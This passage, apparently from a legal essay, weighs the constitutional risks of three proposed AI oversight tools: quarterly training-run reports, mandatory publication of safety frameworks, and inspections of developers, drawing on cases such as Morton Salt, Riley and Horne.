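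The quarterly report carries the least constitutional risk. Developers could be required to report the size, dates and location of each training run and how they protect the model weights. These are mostly facts about a company's own operations, and the company would not have to publish them or endorse anyone's opinion. The report is therefore closer to the SEC filings in *Full Value Advisors* than to the content policies in *X Corp.* The questions are also narrow enough to meet the standard in *Morton Salt*. The risk would grow if developers had to say whether a planned model would be good for society, or if officials could publish the answers whenever they liked.

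A requirement to publish a framework is harder to defend because the framework contains a company's judgements about which risks matter and how much risk to accept. Under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, but the developer could argue that a confidential report would serve that interest with less burden on speech. The government could answer that outside experts and customers can't check a plan they have never seen. Letting each company choose its own standards, as California does, also helps the government's case because the state isn't dictating the framework's conclusions. The legislature could reduce the legal risk further by having companies file their frameworks with an agency that publishes them. The Supreme Court suggested this approach in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) as an alternative to requiring charity fundraisers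 to make disclosures directly to donors.

The inspection is the most vulnerable of the three, but also the easiest to fix. If inspectors had to get a warrant under a neutral schedule, they could still arrive without notice and compare a developer's records with its reports. They should not take a copy of the model's weights, because the company could compare this to the seizure of raisins in *Horne*. For routine checks, officials could instead demand the computer logs behind a quarterly report. Officials would see less this way than an inspector on site, but *Morton Salt* would probably support the demand, and the company could challenge it in court before facing a fine.
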